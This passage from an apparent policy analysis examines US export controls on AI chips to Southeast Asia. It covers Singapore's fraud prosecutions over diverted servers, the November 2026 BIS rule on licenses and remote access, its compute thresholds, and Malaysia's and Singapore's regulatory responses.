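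Police have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a house valued at about S$55 million. They allege that Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, paid for it partly with more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds. The Straits Times reported that Wei faces 11 charges. Lawyers for Wei and the companies told the paper they would contest all of them and asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux". US chip rules changed several times in the period, but that is a better defence against a charge of breaking those rules than against one of lying about the end user.

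More than 21 months after the first charges, the press has reported no verdict. The authorities have not publicly established where the servers went after Malaysia. The charges do not depend on the final destination, because they allege false statements about the end user.

### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

Customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of 2024, second only to the United States. But Tan told Parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, and that these went mostly to large enterprises and the government.

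The difference arises because Nvidia recorded sales by the customer's billing address. Tan explained that global companies commonly centralize billing in a hub, so a company can be invoiced in Singapore for chips that go straight from the factory to a data center in another country. Nvidia said that most shipments linked to its Singapore revenue went elsewhere. Its fiscal 2026 report instead assigned revenue to the country of the customer's headquarters, and the United States, Taiwan and China made up 98 percent, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*.

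The figure of less than 1 percent covers products that Nvidia sold to Singapore. It might leave out chips that Nvidia sold to a server maker elsewhere, even if the finished servers then passed through Singapore, which is roughly the route the servers in the fraud case took. Singapore's re-exports of integrated circuits rose 73.1 percent in the year to October 2026, but that category is much broader than AI chips. None of these numbers measures how many accelerators physically pass through the country.

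Wong said officials know "exactly how" the chips that stay in Singapore are deployed in its data centers, whereas Malaysia's trade minister admitted not knowing who imports such chips.

Adding AI chips to the list would not affect most of the billed sales, because the permit requirement applies when goods cross the border and those shipments never enter Singapore. The requirement might also miss some chips that do pass through. Listed goods outside certain schedules can stay in a free trade zone for up to 21 days if they arrived by air, or 45 days if they arrived by sea, before they need a transshipment permit.

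Brokering rules are better suited to such sales because they apply to people in Singapore who arrange deals between two foreign countries. But slides by Singapore Customs (2025) show that the registration requirement covers only some categories of military goods. The government could add AI chips to the brokering order, though it would have to define them. Fraud law should already cover false statements made from a Singapore office, wherever the chips go.

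### Clarity, neutrality and the gap

Exporters in Singapore work from a published list and usually have a month or two to adjust to a new version. The US letter on Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and the H200 rule of January 2026 did not change their obligations under Singapore law. The approach is also neutral, since Singapore can tell Beijing that it applies only internationally agreed controls and prosecutes dishonesty whoever the victim is. Exporters in Malaysia, by contrast, have to reconcile three official documents that treat the same sale differently.

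The main criticism of relying on fraud law is that it applies only when someone lies. A buyer who tells the supplier the truth, or whom the supplier never asks, commits no fraud. A supplier's employees may also know the real destination, which makes the seller's questions an uncertain safeguard. In a separate case in March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including its co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least US$2.5 billion of AI technology to China.

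Fraud cases also come after the goods have left, and much of the evidence is abroad. In the separate investigation of the cloud company Megaspeed, police had to check declarations made in Singapore against records in other countries. The Ministry of Home Affairs said police had received little help in getting information from Super Micro despite repeated requests to US authorities, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Without records from US companies, Singapore's prosecutors can't prove the diversion that the United States wants Singapore to stop.

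The policy also has diplomatic drawbacks. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, the researcher Kevin Chen reads the November license requirement as a sign of Washington's displeasure over national security and expects stricter US laws to follow. One bill would press partner countries to align their controls on chipmaking equipment or face unilateral US controls on their companies.

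Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said on November 27, 2026 that Singapore's government was reviewing how to strengthen its regulations and monitoring so that the country does not become a conduit for illegal chip sales. He had no measures to announce and said Singapore lacks information about what companies do elsewhere, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore reviewing chip regulations as it engages firms*.

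## The November 2026 US rule and the countries it names

On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licenses for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The same rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, also limits how much computing power data centers outside the United States may rent to Chinese companies. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. BIS changed the destinations, the users and the treatment of chip designers but kept the TPP and density thresholds in 3A090. A foreign list that copies those thresholds therefore still covers the chips the US controls, but it has no equivalent of the new limit on rented computing power.

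### The tiers that BIS never enforced

BIS had tried to regulate AI chips worldwide once before, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licenses for every country and added a control on the weights (the learned numbers) of certain advanced closed AI models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, 18 allies and partners got the easiest access. Most other countries, including the five that BIS named in 2026, faced quotas, and exports to China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed blocked. Small orders needed no license as long as the buyer received no more than 26,900,000 TPP a year from all suppliers combined, or about 1,700 H100s.

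US chipmakers objected strongly to the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) criticized a quota system that covered ordinary computing products, including consumer products, whatever their use. Most of the requirements would have taken effect on May 15, 2025, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

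BIS then left the text in its regulations for another 18 months. A foreign official who copied the published US license table during that time would have copied a worldwide requirement that BIS was not enforcing.

Exporters were also unsure how much BIS had suspended. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the part of the regulations that contained the 2023 license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese and other D:5 companies. On May 31, 2026, BIS explained that the 2023 requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and that the suspension did not cover it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) said this closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore had therefore needed a license throughout.

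Commerce officials also worked on a narrower replacement, and the July 2025 draft covered only Malaysia and Thailand, where chip imports had surged. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* suggested that Washington wanted to favor countries with strong "regulatory alignment", and saw Malaysia's permit directive of the same month as a step in that direction. A month later, Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI* (2025) reported a former official's view that the directive could persuade Washington to relax its plans. BIS did not issue the draft that year, but it still named Malaysia in 2026.

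### Rented computing power and Megaspeed

The 2023 rules restricted selling chips to Chinese companies, but most companies thought renting was still legal. BIS had earlier advised that its export regulations did not cover renting computing power, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies could therefore use chips in Southeast Asia that they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Engineers from one Chinese company reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, trained models on American chips there and planned to take the models home.

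Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, drew public attention to this business. It runs data centers in Malaysia and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Singapore's police and customs began investigating it and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases, and US officials checked its site that June. The Straits Times reported in 2026 that the police had found insufficient evidence of offenses by Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Singapore still barred her from returning. Megaspeed denies sending chips to China and says it complies with US export rules.

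From late October 2026, press reports linked Alice Huang to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board reversed his resignation on November 23. Commerce officials meanwhile faced criticism for doing nothing about Megaspeed.

The scandal probably affected the timing of the rule more than its content. Reuters reported on the day of the resignation that Chinese AI companies were already trying to secure capacity abroad before a rule arrived. An earlier press account of the draft had also listed Norway and South Africa, which do not appear in the final version. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had drafted the rule and ordered its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign that US agencies disagreed about issuing the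 rule.

### Licenses for five countries

BIS justified its choice of countries by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The license requirement covers 3A090 chips, the servers that contain them and related items. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within each country, so a company in Kuala Lumpur needs a US license even to sell its used H100 servers to a neighboring company. Most license exceptions are unavailable.

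A license is unnecessary if the final recipient or end user has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in the United States. This exempts the large American cloud companies. In return, the supplier must report each month on its shipments to such recipients. According to the National Law Review (2026), the report is due on the first business day of the following month and must state:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
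- the final destination and any further end users;
- the list code, product name and TPP;
- the quantity and the date.

The table shows the effect on Nvidia's B200, a newer chip whose TPP of about 36,000 is too high for the case-by-case policy on sales to China.

| Buyer of B200 chips for use in Malaysia | US license | Review |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | not needed, but the supplier reports monthly | none |
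| Malaysian bank | needed | case by case |
| Malaysian company buying from another Malaysian company | needed | case by case |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company | needed, as since 2023 | presumption of denial |

In one respect, BIS now treats the five countries more strictly than some countries it has long watched. The rule replaces the unenforced worldwide requirement with one that covers Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS uses for national security and missile concerns, as well as D:5. Countries in D:1 and D:4 get a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Malaysian applicants do not get this presumption.

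### Foundries and chip designers

BIS also tightened the presumption that advanced chips made by a foundry fall under 3A090.a. A foundry or packaging company could previously overcome that presumption by vouching for the chip's transistor count. It can no longer do so if the designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five named countries. In general, BIS must now have approved or authorized the designer.

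This affects Malaysia's own industry. The packaging firm KESM Industries is on BIS's approved list, but its confirmation of a chip's transistor count apparently no longer clears the chip if the designer is in Malaysia, however modest the chip. Malaysian designers cannot get authorized status either, because only companies from Taiwan and certain US partner countries are eligible. Their remaining option is full approval. In April, BIS had extended the application deadline for that to December 31, 2026.

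A second change requires foundries and packaging companies to get a license to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorized the chip's designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers without approval will face immediate disruption.

### The control on remote access

Under the new data center control, a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer covered chips if it knows that they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of the chips in a group. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data center.

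The control applies to data centers in any foreign country, including those that American companies run. An American cloud company in Johor needs no license to receive its chips, but it needs one to rent Chinese customers more than the limit. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- *Linked data centers.* BIS adds together sites that share workloads "as a unified whole", even if the link is only digital. If a Beijing company rents 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Jakarta through one pooled service, all 1,000 count.
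- *Indirect access.* A license is also necessary if a permitted customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company.
- *Later changes.* BIS treats a switch to a restricted use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips stay in their racks. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn recipients about this.
- *Customer checks.* Suppliers must obtain the data center's records on who owns or controls its customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

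The control exempts access that serves only a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks or suggests products or content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A Shanghai video company could therefore rent thousands of chips to choose clips for its viewers without a license under this control, but it would lose the exemption if the same system also generated captions.

Data centers that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to such companies have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to get a license to continue. BIS did not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that the term includes anything above 12 million TPP. WilmerHale points out that BIS also did not say which prohibition these licenses would lift.

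BIS also reinterpreted the 2023 rule. It now says that the phrase "for an entity" always covered chips whose main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing, was a Chinese company, and it advises companies in violation to disclose this voluntarily. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice on cloud services. In the May 2026 guidance, BIS had also told bona fide data center operators who otherwise complied with its rules that they did not have to stop ongoing activity. An operator who relied on those statements may now have to report itself.

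### From one chip's speed to a data center's capacity

The US first used TPP in 2023 to classify individual chips. The Diffusion Rule used it to measure a buyer's annual purchases, and the H200 rule of January 2026 used it to compare shipments to China with shipments to US customers. The November rule applies it to the computing capacity that customers can access at a given time.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them have a combined TPP of 11,984,824 and 758 have 12,000,656. The limit is therefore 757 H100s. National Law Review made the same conversion for other products.

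| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" because the Diffusion Rule let a buyer acquire more than twice that amount without a license. Smaller installations will reach it as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance in Nvidia's datacenter chips doubled about every 1.43 years. If that pace continues, a single rack of 72 chips would exceed the threshold by about 2028.

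The limit applies to the total TPP rented, regardless of how long the rental lasts. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year without reaching it, but renting 800 for one day would exceed it. BIS appears to add together the chips rented by all covered customers, so two unrelated Chinese companies that each rented 400 H100s from the same data center would also exceed the limit. Only chips on the US list count toward the total. About 5,070 H20s would equal the limit by TPP alone, but the H20 is outside 3A090, so a data center could apparently rent out any number of them.

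The 50 percent test works differently, as four hypothetical data centers outside the United States show.

| H100s in the data center | Rented to one Beijing company | Share | Over 12,000,000 TPP | Over 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% | no | yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | no | no |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | yes | no |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 67% | yes | yes |

A small data center can therefore need a license because it depends on one Chinese customer, and a large one because of how much it rents out. Another government could easily copy the first test if it had customer records. The second would require it to know the chip models in each data center, which customers used them and how the sites were connected.

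### Would a list entry ease access?

When BIS reviews an application for one of the five countries, it considers US national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export control regime, and the country's coordination with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian bank's chances of getting chips therefore depend partly on how well Malaysian customs officers and prosecutors enforce export controls.

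The November 2026 rule gives Malaysia and Singapore a new reason to put AI chips on their strategic item lists. Listing the chips would let their officials stop a shipment without evidence of a link to weapons, and an American licensing officer could cite the listing as proof of stronger export controls. The United States has rewarded countries for matching its controls before, through the Implemented Export Controls exception, but never for AI chips.

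Listing the chips would probably have only a modest effect. BIS has not said how it measures effectiveness or promised anything to countries that list them. Malaysia adopted the American thresholds in July 2025, although only under its catch-all control, and BIS still named it. Singapore was prosecuting people for lying to server makers, and officials on both sides described their cooperation as strong, but BIS named it too. Most importantly, control lists cover goods that cross a border, so listing would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Johor, which is the main problem the US rule addresses.

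The United Arab Emirates got better access by a different route. BIS announced in July that the Emirati government and certain companies could receive AI chips without a license (*News and Updates*, 2026). It cited the country's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to prevent diversion and its promise to invest in American AI infrastructure, but did not mention a control list. Malaysia could offer assurances against diversion, but it has no comparable military relationship with the United States.

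The Secretary of Commerce can add to the five countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Lawyers' accounts of the rule describe no procedure for removing a country, so BIS would presumably have to amend the regulation. Until then, the five can benefit from the rule's case-by-case review if BIS approves most applications quickly. They could also end up worse off, because the Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Four days after the rule took effect, BIS added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to that list, according to the related documents listed with PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special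 U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

### Malaysia's response

A week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. On November 18 he said that operators should comply with the new US restrictions, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The government is also considering a law to monitor data centers and their chip use.

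The disclosure duty will be limited to GPUs subject to US export controls, a phrase that could mean several things. BIS treats all US-origin goods as subject to its regulations, so on the broadest reading the duty would cover every Nvidia gaming card. If the phrase means chips on the US list, Malaysian officials have to follow each BIS amendment to know what operators must declare. If it means chips that need a US license, the American cloud companies would not have to report theirs, because the November rule exempts them. Under all three readings, a Chinese accelerator made without American technology would go unreported, though it uses as much power and could serve the same customers.

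Johari's December 1 request for a list of buyers shows a more basic dependence, since Malaysia has no register of chip imports. The United States has been collecting much of the missing information since November 19, because most lawful shipments of listed chips to Malaysia now require a license application or a monthly report that identifies the recipient. If Washington shared these records, Malaysian customs could check exports against them for the first time.

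The records would still contain little about the chips that reached Malaysia before the rule, when Megaspeed made its purchases, and nothing about smuggled ones. US licensing data are also normally confidential, so Malaysia would need US approval each time it wanted them. A Malaysian import declaration for listed chips, which the planned data center law could create, would be more reliable and would not need that approval.

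BIS officials need Malaysia's cooperation to visit a data center, and during a visit they can confirm that the servers are still there but not who logs in to them. For that they need customer contracts and usage logs, which Malaysian officials may have no power to demand. The US rule requires suppliers to collect some of this information through the data center's customer checks, and they send it to BIS on request. Malaysia would enforce a control whose definitions, evidence and licensing decisions all come from Washington, while its own courts could punish only breaches of Malaysian law. A domestic duty to keep customer records would give Malaysian officials evidence they could use themselves.

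### Legal doubts and economic costs

The main legal objection is that Congress has not clearly given BIS power over computing services. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which suggests the agency thought it needed new authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS avoids part of the problem by regulating the chips and treating a change of user as a transfer. A data center operator outside the United States could still argue that nothing moved and that it had only sold a service.

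Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in the matter, lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. The rule does leave a strange gap because it covers only foreign data centers. A Chinese company that needs a license to rent 800 H100s in Johor could rent them in Texas without one. This may be deliberate, since American authorities can more easily inspect a data center in Texas, and the business would go to US companies. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as proof that America was serious about closing loopholes, according to Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*.

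The exemption for US companies also gives them an advantage over local competitors in the five countries. An American cloud company can expand in Malaysia as soon as its supplier has chips, but a Malaysian competitor must first apply for a license and wait for approval. If licensing is slow, local operators will lose customers to American ones even when BIS approves every application.

Estimates of the total cost are scarce. BIS's announcement gave no figure for the chips or customers affected, according to The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026). The German market report *Chip-Exportkontrollen* says that shares of data center companies in Kuala Lumpur fell by more than 10 percent the day after the announcement, but that fall reflected investors' fears before anyone knew how BIS would treat applications. In CIMB's worst case, Malaysia would lose 0.19 percentage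 points of growth in 2027. That is a small loss for the whole economy but would be a heavy one for a sector that has attracted nearly US$100 billion of investment since 2021. Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong expected some manageable effect on transshipments, but he was more concerned about local companies and data centers that use the chips in Singapore.
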